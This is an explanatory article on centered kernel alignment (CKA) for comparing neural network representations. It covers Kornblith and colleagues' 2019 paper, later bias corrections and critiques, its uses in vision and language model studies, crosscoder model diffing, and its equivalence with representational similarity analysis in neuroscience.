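# Simon Kornblith's influence on methods for comparing neural representations

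## What is CKA, and why did researchers adopt it?

In 2019, Simon Kornblith and three colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to measure how similarly two neural networks represent the same inputs. Kornblith, a machine learning researcher, was then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined Google Brain in July 2017 and moved to Anthropic in September 2023, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He now leads a team at Anthropic that works on new architectures and algorithms for its language model, Claude, according to *Simon Kornblith*, his profile page at the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

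*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights usually end up about equally accurate, yet earlier studies had suggested that their intermediate layers had little in common. The paper's results suggest that this apparent difference came from the similarity measures then in use.

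In this literature, a representation is the list of numbers (activations) that a layer produces for each input. Feeding n images to a network and recording the p neurons of one layer gives a table X with n rows and p columns. A second network gives a table Y for the same images. The tables can't be compared column by column because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections doesn't change what the network computes. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), an early paper to use CKA, describes the problem as the lack of any natural correspondence between hidden neurons in different networks. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons. Even a clever matching of neurons can miss what the layers share, because an important feature may be spread over many neurons, as Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith point out in *Do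 Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020).

### Which differences should a measure ignore?

A similarity measure, a formula that turns two representations into one score, must therefore ignore some differences between X and Y. Most of the 2019 paper's argument is about which differences a measure should ignore.

Multiplying X by an invertible matrix A mixes the neurons together, stretching some directions and shrinking others, but loses no information. If the next layer multiplies its input by weights W, it can take XA as input instead of X and produce the same output once W is replaced with A⁻¹W. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a measure should therefore give X and XA the same score.

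Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has that property. It finds the weighted sum of the neurons in X and the weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Two variants were designed to be less sensitive to noise. SVCCA first discards the directions in which a representation varies least, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation.

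Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections to similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. One is a theorem that if two representations X and Y both have rank n, where n is the number of examples, any such measure gives them the same score against any third representation Z. A representation can have rank n only if it has at least as many neurons as examples.

The proof, in Kornblith and colleagues' appendix, is short. X has n rows and p columns, with p at least n. Adding p − n rows that span the directions X leaves out gives a square, invertible matrix X′, and the same step turns Y into Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. Since multiplying X by A doesn't change its score against Z, X and Y must have the same score against Z. So on 1,000 images, such a measure gives a trained layer of 1,000 neurons the same score as random noise of the same width.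 This matters in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples.

The other objection is that these maps affect training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what a network learns. Kornblith and colleagues also observed that networks started from different random weights develop similar large principal components, the directions that carry most of the variance. A measure that ignores all invertible maps can't take the size of these components into account, so it gives the same score to two networks that agree only on their largest components and to two that agree only on their smallest.

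Kornblith and his colleagues settled on a narrower rule. A measure should be unaffected by orthogonal transformations, such as rotations and reorderings of the neurons, which preserve the distances between examples. It should also be unaffected by uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number. But it should be sensitive to the separate rescaling of individual neurons. Any invertible matrix can be broken down into an orthogonal transformation, a rescaling of separate axes and another orthogonal transformation, so a measure unaffected by both operations would be unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, and the theorem would apply to it.

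### The formula

CKA avoids matching neurons by comparing examples. For each network, compute how similar every input is to every other input, and then ask whether the two resulting similarity matrices agree. With dot products as the notion of similarity, the matrices are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each with n rows and n columns whatever the widths of the layers. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up gives a quantity that can also be computed from the neurons:

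sum over all i, j of (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The left side measures agreement between two patterns of similarity among examples. The right side pairs every neuron of X with every neuron of Y, squares the dot product of each pair's activations over the inputs, and adds up the results. Because the two sides are equal, one number measures both, and a researcher can compute whichever side takes less computation.

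Linear CKA subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by the size of the two representations, so that uniform scaling drops out:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. CKA can also use measures of similarity other than the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues tried the RBF kernel, under which similarity decreases with distance, but it gave similar results in most experiments, so they used the linear version by default.

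Very little of this formula was new, and the paper cites the earlier work. Research on kernel methods had introduced kernel alignment in 2002 and its centred form by 2012. The numerator is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With dot products, CKA equals the RV coefficient (1976) and Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951). The idea of comparing similarity matrices came from representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience, which is closely related to CKA mathematically. Kornblith and colleagues added the argument about what a similarity measure should ignore, applied CKA to trained networks and devised a test to compare the candidate measures.

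A small example shows how CKA and CCA part ways. A principal component of a representation is a pattern of high and low values over the inputs, together with the variance that the pattern carries. Let two representations each have two components, one with variance 9 and one with variance 1. Linear CKA can be rewritten as a sum over pairs of components, in which each pair contributes

(variance in X) × (variance in Y) × (squared overlap of the two patterns),

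divided by √(9² + 1²) × √(9² + 1²) = 82. If the representations share only the large component, the sum is 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 and CKA is 81/82, or 0.99. If they share only the small one, CKA is 1/82, or 0.01. Mean squared CCA leaves the variances out. It adds up the squared overlaps and divides by the number of components, which gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 both times.

The values 0.99 and 0.01 are better answers than 0.5 and 0.5 only if a direction's variance reflects its importance. A low-variance direction can still matter to what a network does, but the formula gives it almost no weight. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledged this limitation when they called similarity between representations an ill-defined problem and left open whether other weightings would suit some purposes better.

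### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and his coauthors proposed a sanity check for choosing between similarity measures. Researchers train several copies of one architecture from different random starting weights, then use a measure to find the layer in one copy that is most similar to each layer in another. If the measure is sensible, each layer's closest match should be the layer at the same depth.

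Kornblith and colleagues ran the check on ten small convolutional networks with ten layers each, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They repeated it on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and they could read the representation at four points inside each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches they reported. For Transformers, it gives the lowest and highest percentages across the four points.

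| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 to 95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 to 89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 to 90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |

CKA was far more accurate than the other methods on the convolutional networks. Excluding the output layer leaves nine layers, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Most CCA-based methods did no better than that, and the best reached 15.1%. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, reached 45.4%. HSIC without the normalisation reached only 22.2%, so much of CKA's accuracy comes from dividing by the size of the representations.

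The Transformer results are much less one-sided. Every measure did reasonably well, and plain CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This is likely because the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons in a layer, so the theorem's condition was far from being met. Linear CKA did better only after the step in each sublayer that rescales its channels separately. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% before that step to 95.6% after it, while the accuracy of CCA, which ignores such rescaling by construction, stayed at 87.8%. The scale of individual channels evidently carried information that was consistent across trained networks.

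The test also assumes that layers at the same depth are each other's closest counterparts. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, class it as "grounding by design", meaning that the experimenter builds groups of representations that ought to be alike and checks whether a measure recovers them. Such a test is valid only if the grouping is right, which is hard to dispute for identical architectures trained on identical data. Even then, passing the test shows only that a measure can rank layers, not what a score of, say, 0.7 means.

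Kornblith and colleagues then applied CKA to a convolutional network that they made deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 95.0%. At eight times the depth, accuracy fell to 91.9%, and CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer of the deepest network stopped improving less than halfway through, which supported the CKA result. They also found that wider networks resemble one another more, and that early layers become highly similar at smaller widths than later layers do. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, developed similar early layers, and neither resembled an untrained network much.

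### Small samples and the debiased estimator

The theorem does not apply to CKA, but CKA has a different weakness when there are few examples. Two representations with nothing in common should score 0, and ordinary linear CKA scores them above 0. The size of this error can be calculated by hand.

Let X and Y be unrelated tables of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each with n examples and d neurons, and ignore the small effect of subtracting means.

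1. Consider the top line of CKA, the sum of products of matching entries in the two similarity matrices. For two different examples, the entries are unrelated between the networks, and their products average out to 0.
2. For an example compared with itself, the entry is a sum of d squares, so it is about d in both networks. The product is about d². There are n such entries on the diagonal, which makes the top line about nd².
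3. The bottom line needs the sum of squared entries of one similarity matrix. The n diagonal entries contribute about d² each. The roughly n² entries off the diagonal contribute about d each. The total is about nd² + n²d, or nd(n + d).
4. The two representations have the same width, so the bottom line as a whole is also nd(n + d). Dividing gives nd² / nd(n + d) = d/(n + d).

When d equals n, pure noise scores 0.5. With 1,000 images and layers of 4,000 neurons, it scores 0.8. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a more general approximation for unequal widths, which reduces to d/(n + d + 1) when the widths match. They compared a random table of 1,024 examples and 1,024 neurons with other random tables, from 10 to 250,000 neurons wide. Their approximation rises from about 0.07 to about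 0.7 as the second table widens, even though the tables are unrelated. A researcher who compares one set of recordings with layers of different widths could easily mistake such a rise for a real difference in similarity.

Step 2 shows where the error comes from: every example is perfectly similar to itself, in any network, and the diagonal records nothing else. The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Le Song and colleagues had derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2007 that does so. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues use, K and L are the two similarity matrices with their diagonals set to zero, **1** is a column of ones, and

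HSIC₁ = [ tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀKL**1** / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term, the trace of KL, adds up the products over pairs of different examples. The other two terms subtract the means without reintroducing self-comparisons. Replacing HSIC with HSIC₁ in the numerator and denominator of CKA gives debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1 and can fall slightly below zero. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, it stayed at zero however wide the second table became. They also shuffled brain scans so that the scans no longer matched the images that had produced them. Ordinary CKA between the scans and a vision network barely dropped, while debiased CKA went to zero.

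The correction also made CKA feasible for large networks. Ordinary CKA needs the activations for the whole dataset in memory at once. The expected value of HSIC₁ does not depend on the number of examples, so Nguyen and colleagues could average it over batches of 256 images.

Debiased CKA can still be biased when an experimenter records only some of the neurons, as in almost any brain recording. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) examined this case in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features*. Debiasing corrects for comparing an example with itself, which inflates CKA's numerator, but comparing a neuron with itself also inflates the denominator, so the debiased score comes out too low. In one of their simulations, two populations were perfectly aligned over 300 dimensions, with 200 neurons sampled from each. Their formula for the bias predicts a debiased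 score of about 0.4 where the true value is 1. They offer an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling, but some error remains because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance that uses the same ingredients but subtracts where CKA divides, and the square of this distance does have an unbiased estimator.

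### Adoption

Researchers have kept using CKA despite these problems. An abridged version of the 2019 paper won the best research paper award at a workshop on debugging machine learning models. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists CKA among the most widely used metrics for comparing representations across architectures. Chun and colleagues call it the "de facto standard" in machine learning. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call it "a dominant tool" in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), although they recalibrate its scores against shuffled data. In November 2026 Xiong and colleagues still described it as popular. These are passing remarks rather than counts of papers, but three of the four come from people pointing out CKA's faults, who had little reason to exaggerate its standing.

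CKA began as a tool for analysing trained networks, but some researchers now use it in training. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) minimises 1 minus linear CKA to make a target network's representations more similar to those of a guide network. *MIPIC* (2026) uses CKA in self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs or internal representations. It gives two reasons for preferring CKA to CCA: CCA takes a lot of computation on very wide layers, and it is sensitive to simple transformations of the features. The first reason is fair, but the second is close to the reverse of the 2019 argument that CCA ignored too many transformations. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why models forget less under online reinforcement learning, includes CKA among its measures. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) applies a variant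 restricted to nearest neighbours to models of molecules and materials.

As CKA became popular, its name also came to cover several variants. Murphy and colleagues noted that the uncorrected version kept appearing in publications years after the correction was available. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) gathered the code that accompanied published studies and found that implementations with the same name often returned different numbers. Each study also tended to implement its own small subset of CKA variants, which makes scores hard to compare across papers.

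## What has CKA shown about vision and language models, and where does it mislead?

In follow-up work, Kornblith used CKA to examine how representations change from layer to layer. He wrote three such papers with Maithra Raghu, lead author of the 2017 paper on SVCCA, the method CKA was meant to improve on. Thao Nguyen, who started the work during a Google residency, led two of them.

### The block structure

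Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks (ResNets) of many widths and depths. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. For each network, they computed CKA between every pair of layers and drew the scores as a heatmap. Both axes list the layers from input to output, and brighter cells mean higher scores. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself. If the representation changes steadily with depth, cells get darker farther from the diagonal. ResNet heatmaps also show a checkerboard pattern, because the layers just after a shortcut resemble one another more than the layers inside the blocks.

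In very wide or very deep networks, a large bright square appeared, mostly in the later layers. Nguyen and colleagues called it the block structure. It depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. Narrower networks didn't show the square when trained on the full dataset, but they did when trained on a smaller one.

Some of the layers in the square are redundant. Simple classifiers trained on each layer barely improved inside the square, and deleting blocks from the middle stage of the network barely reduced accuracy. But each layer still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input. The high scores came from a single principal component, which carried most of the variance and passed from layer to layer almost unchanged. When one component dominates in each of two layers, CKA reduces to the squared overlap between those two components. When Nguyen and colleagues removed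 the dominant component, the square nearly vanished.

Copies of the same architecture with different starting weights also developed a square. Layers outside the squares resembled their counterparts in other copies, but layers inside them did not. The layers in one network's square shared their largest component, which dominates the CKA score, but this component differed between copies.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the large component to a few inputs. Most test images contributed little to it, but some contributed orders of magnitude more than the median image. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one copy of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another. When the researchers left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, the square disappeared in all three copies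 they examined, and in one copy leaving out 1% was enough.

They also tested whether the colour itself was responsible by filling whole images with the colour of their top-left pixel. In the "blue" network, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the originals, while plain white ones had much less effect. The "white" network showed the opposite pattern.

A bright square can therefore depend on a small share of the inputs. Before concluding that a run of layers is redundant, a researcher can check how much variance the first component carries and redraw the heatmap without the most extreme inputs. A network also doesn't need the block structure to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues removed it without hurting accuracy by penalising any first component that carried more than 20% of a layer's variance. They tested large networks trained on fairly small image datasets and left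 large language models to later work.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring parts of an image, so a network needs many layers to combine information from distant parts. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which can combine information from any two patches in the first layer. Both designs classify images well. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to find out whether they do so with similar representations. They compared four ViTs with two convolutional networks (ResNets), mostly trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection.

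The ResNet heatmaps divided into stages, with low scores between early and late layers, whereas the ViT heatmaps were nearly uniform. Raghu and colleagues also compared the two designs with each other and found that the lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT. In the largest pair, the lowest 100 layers of the ResNet best matched the lowest 30 of the ViT (they counted intermediate steps as layers). The top third of the ViT did not resemble any part of the ResNet as closely, probably because those layers mainly process an extra token that the ViT uses for classification.

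To explain the uniform pattern in the heatmaps, Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the shortcut connections in one block. The layers in the heatmap then split into two groups, one on each side of that block, and removing the shortcuts from a middle block lowered performance by 4%. This is good evidence that the shortcuts carry early representations through to late layers.

Another experiment compared attention heads, the parallel units that make up self-attention, in ViT's first block with early ResNet layers. Some of these heads combine nearby patches and others combine distant ones. The heads that combined nearby patches had the representations most similar to ResNet's, and CKA fell steadily as the distance grew. Early ViT layers thus differ from early ResNet layers at least partly because they already use information from the whole image.

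The amount of training data mattered too. A ViT trained on only 3% of JFT-300M had lower layers very similar to those of a ViT trained on the full dataset, but its higher layers needed much more data to become similar. When trained only on ImageNet, a smaller dataset, the two largest ViTs did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and performed much worse. Raghu and colleagues noted as a limitation of their study that CKA reduces a whole comparison to one number.

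### Changing CKA without changing the network

The dominant images are a natural example of a more general weakness of CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of the points in a representation can greatly reduce its CKA with the original, even if the network behaves as before.

CKA can mislead because of the weight it gives to variance. For example, we can subtract the means from a representation X, copy it, and move a share ρ of the points in the copy by a distance c in one direction.

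1. The move adds a new pattern over the inputs, with one value for those that moved and another for those that did not. The variance of this pattern is c²ρ(1 − ρ), so it grows with the square of the distance.
2. When c is large, the new pattern outweighs everything else. The copy's similarity matrix then records little except which inputs moved.
3. CKA between the original and the copy now depends on how well the original already separated those two groups.

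As c grows, the score approaches

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖μ‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

Here μ is the average original representation of the inputs that moved, the mean of ‖x‖² is the average squared length over all inputs, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the representation varies. Suppose that one input out of 10,000 moves, that it has average length, and that D is 25. The limit is then 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved. The move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

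Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted its representations of one class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations quickly dropped to 0, while a single linear classifier still labelled both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image could also cause a large drop, but only over a much greater distance.

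They then altered the heatmap of a whole network. Starting from a network with 85.9% accuracy, they continued training to keep its outputs the same while bringing its heatmap closer to a target they had chosen. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all layers look alike and 85.4% when they made all layers look different. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers they had made look alike, a group of points from one class had moved far from the rest, although neither training goal specified this.

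CKA can also be high when researchers would expect it to be low. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. The early layers scored relatively high in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful for classification. This fits poorly with the 2019 paper, which found little similarity between trained and untrained networks.

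These experiments prove that a heatmap doesn't determine what a network does, but not that ordinary training often produces misleading heatmaps, since the researchers had to train deliberately for the most extreme cases. Davari and colleagues wrote that it was "not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA" and that some of these transformations may never arise in many applications. They were more worried about models whose training the researcher doesn't know or control, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet. But the blue and white backgrounds arose in ordinary training, so the problem isn't purely artificial.

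### Model stitching

Model stitching is a more direct test than CKA of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak argued for it over CKA in their 2021 paper *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. The experimenter freezes two trained networks, takes the early layers of one and the late layers of the other, and trains a small layer to join them. The stitching penalty is the increase in the combined network's error over that of the network that supplied the late layers. The joining layer must be simple, or it could learn the task itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high.

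Stitching and CKA sometimes give very different results. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with a network that had learned its features without labels. CKA between matching layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. They also stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the stitched networks had nearly the same error as the originals at every layer. These pairs included 164-layer ResNets, the architecture in which Nguyen and colleagues found blue and white backgrounds, so the dominant component may differ between two copies without affecting the information that later layers use.

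Stitching has other advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a joining layer can discard them. A stitching penalty of 3% is also easy to interpret, unlike a CKA score of 0.8. Because stitching is not symmetric, it can show that one representation is better than another. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, whereas CKA could only have measured how different the two networks' representations were.

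A low stitching penalty shows that the early layers of one network supply what the late layers of the other need for a particular task, but the two networks may still represent other information differently, because the joining layer can discard whatever the task doesn't require. Each comparison also requires new training, and stitching different architectures requires careful design of the joining layer. CKA needs no training or task labels, and it describes the overall arrangement of the inputs, including parts that the task doesn't use. It is a reasonable choice for surveying hundreds of pairs of layers, but checking whether two layers are interchangeable requires a test like stitching.

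### Comparing language models

Several recent studies use CKA to find which layers of a language model change during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models with their fine-tuned versions at every layer. The models had different numbers of layers, so the study plotted CKA against relative depth. The largest changes came in the later layers for every model and task. The study had already tested how well each layer's activations predicted the answer when passed through the model's output step, but added CKA because that test can't measure how much the representation changed.

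*SliceFine* (2025) examined six language tasks and varied the rank of the update, which limits how many independent directions fine-tuning can change. On two tasks that involve recognising paraphrases, CKA between the fine-tuned and original models stayed high even at the highest rank tested, 7. On sentiment classification and on judging whether sentences are grammatical, CKA fell as the rank rose, especially in the upper layers.

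The clearest numbers come from a translation study, *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), which examined whether the weights of models fine-tuned for different languages can be merged into one model. It compared the fine-tuned models with their common starting point and with one another. At layer 36, CKA between models for different languages was often above 0.95 on the source side but in some cases fell below 0.20 on the target side. According to the study, such low scores suggest that fine-tuning reorganised the representations for each language, which may make the weights hard to merge.

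All three studies found that fine-tuning affects upper layers most, at least on some tasks. This is partly expected, because any change in an early layer also alters the inputs to every later one. CKA alone can't show whether a layer's representations changed because of its inputs or its own weights, or whether the change affects the model's answers.

CKA also helps match layers between models of different sizes. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared the layers of different-sized Llama 2 chat models on programming problems and found the highest similarities between layers at corresponding depths. The paper presents this as support for using layer outputs to transfer knowledge from one model to another.

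*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a model the same question under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and uses CKA to compare the model's activations at each layer over the question's tokens. A question has far fewer tokens than a layer has neurons, and the uncorrected CKA formula inflates scores under that condition. That is a good reason to add other measures and activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see how the output changes.

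Another difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites Longon and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that this overlap can distort standard similarity measures. If two models contained the same features but arranged them differently, their scores would understate what they share.

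### Model diffing: finding what changed

A CKA score measures how much a layer changed, but it doesn't identify the change. It can also miss important changes if they affect only directions with little variance.

Model diffing aims to find the specific differences between two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018, a year before the CKA paper. Programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed, and the team hoped that safety reviewers could do something similar with AI models.

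This line of work arose independently of CKA. Crosscoders, its best-known tool, developed from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When Lindsey and colleagues recount the history, they name SVCCA and model stitching but mention later similarity measures only as a group. Kornblith had moved to Anthropic, where they worked, but he is not listed as an author or in the acknowledgements.

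A crosscoder compares two models in three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations of a chosen layer in each.
2. Encode both sets of activations as one shared list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations from the list, using a separate direction for each feature in each model.

A crosscoder feature counts as specific to the fine-tuned model if its direction has almost zero length in the original model but not in the fine-tuned one. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features, or about 0.5%, were specific to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive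 to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings.

Some of those features may not have been specific to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original training method creates false differences. It penalises the length of each feature's direction in both models, so training can shrink a direction to zero in the base model even when the concept is present there. The base model's version of a concept may also be captured by other features. Minder and colleagues tested for these false differences by measuring how well each supposedly new feature helped reconstruct the base model's activations.

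Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original method found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the test. They then used BatchTopK, a method that drops the length penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed. These included features for refusing requests and for detecting false statements by the user.

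Minder and colleagues also looked for causal evidence that these features affected behaviour, which a CKA score can't provide. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%.

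Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that the model learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now responds to different inputs. When fine-tuning is narrow, features shared by both models take up nearly all of the crosscoder's list, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a training term for the difference between the models. Other researchers have extended the method beyond fine-tuning. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features across checkpoints from a model's initial training, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

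## How has CKA been used to compare networks with brains and human judgments?

Neuroscientists were comparing representations without matching individual neurons a decade before the 2019 CKA paper. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, a researcher presents the same stimuli to two systems, measures the distance between each system's responses to every pair of stimuli, and correlates the two resulting tables. The CKA paper drew on RSA, and perception researchers soon adopted CKA. For *Visual perception of liquids*, a 2020 study of human vision, researchers trained one network architecture 100 times from different starting weights. All 100 networks performed very similarly to people, and CKA between their first layers was just below 1.

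### The equivalence of CKA and RSA

CKA and RSA usually give different numbers, and the research communities that use them seldom cite each other. Alex Williams, a neuroscientist at New York University, showed in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025) that the two become identical once RSA includes a centering step. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of a system's responses to stimuli i and j, and let Dᵢⱼ be the squared distance between those responses.

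1. Expanding the square gives Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.
2. Centering a table makes every row and every column average zero. The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i, so subtracting the row mean removes it. The term Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so subtracting the column mean removes that too.
3. The centered distance table is therefore −2 times the centered dot-product table.
4. CKA multiplies the matching entries of two centered tables, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the tables. If RSA does the same with distances, the factors of −2 cancel and the score is linear CKA.

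Centering can change the result a good deal. Suppose one system places three stimuli at 1, −1 and 0 along a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The two patterns are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the three pairs of stimuli are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Without centering, the similarity between these two sets of distances is 1/3. Williams gives a similar example and notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can score lower than 1/3 without centering.

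The equivalence lets researchers use statistical methods developed for RSA with CKA, and vice versa. It does not cover the versions of RSA, common in studies of human judgments, that compare the ranks of the distances. Williams also left open whether centering is always desirable.

### From similarity to distance

Williams had already worked with Kornblith on a different problem. A CKA score can rank pairs of networks, but many methods for sorting large collections of objects need a true distance. A true distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Subtracting CKA from 1 does not give such a distance. For example, when representations have one component each, CKA is the squared cosine of the angle between their patterns. If B is 30 degrees from both A and C, and A and C are 60 degrees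 apart, then B is 0.25 from each of them, but A is 0.75 from C, which is more than the 0.5 the inequality allows.

One remedy is to convert the score into an angle by taking its arccosine. The three distances become about 41, 41 and 76 degrees, which obey the inequality. Chun and colleagues call this version angular CKA and credit it to Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. That paper, which Williams and Kornblith wrote with Erin Kunz and Scott Linderman, built a whole family of distances by borrowing from statistical shape analysis, where two outlines have the same shape if one can be rotated onto the other:

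d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all allowed transformations T

The researcher chooses which transformations to allow. Allowing only reorderings of the neurons gives a stricter comparison than allowing all rotations and reflections. If the researcher first equalises the variance in every direction, invertible linear maps don't affect the distance, as in CCA. The formula gives a true distance if the allowed transformations preserve lengths and the set includes the inverse of each transformation and the combination of any two. Otherwise, the result could depend on whether X is matched to Y or Y to X.

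Williams and colleagues checked how often older measures break the triangle inequality in 2,000 image classifiers and in recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, made while the animals watched a two-minute film clip. A dissimilarity based on the mean canonical correlation broke the inequality for 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions and for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks. A standard version of RSA broke it for 14 pairs of regions. Even the rare violations in the brain data mattered somewhat, because the old measure and the corrected one produced different trees when used to sort the regions.

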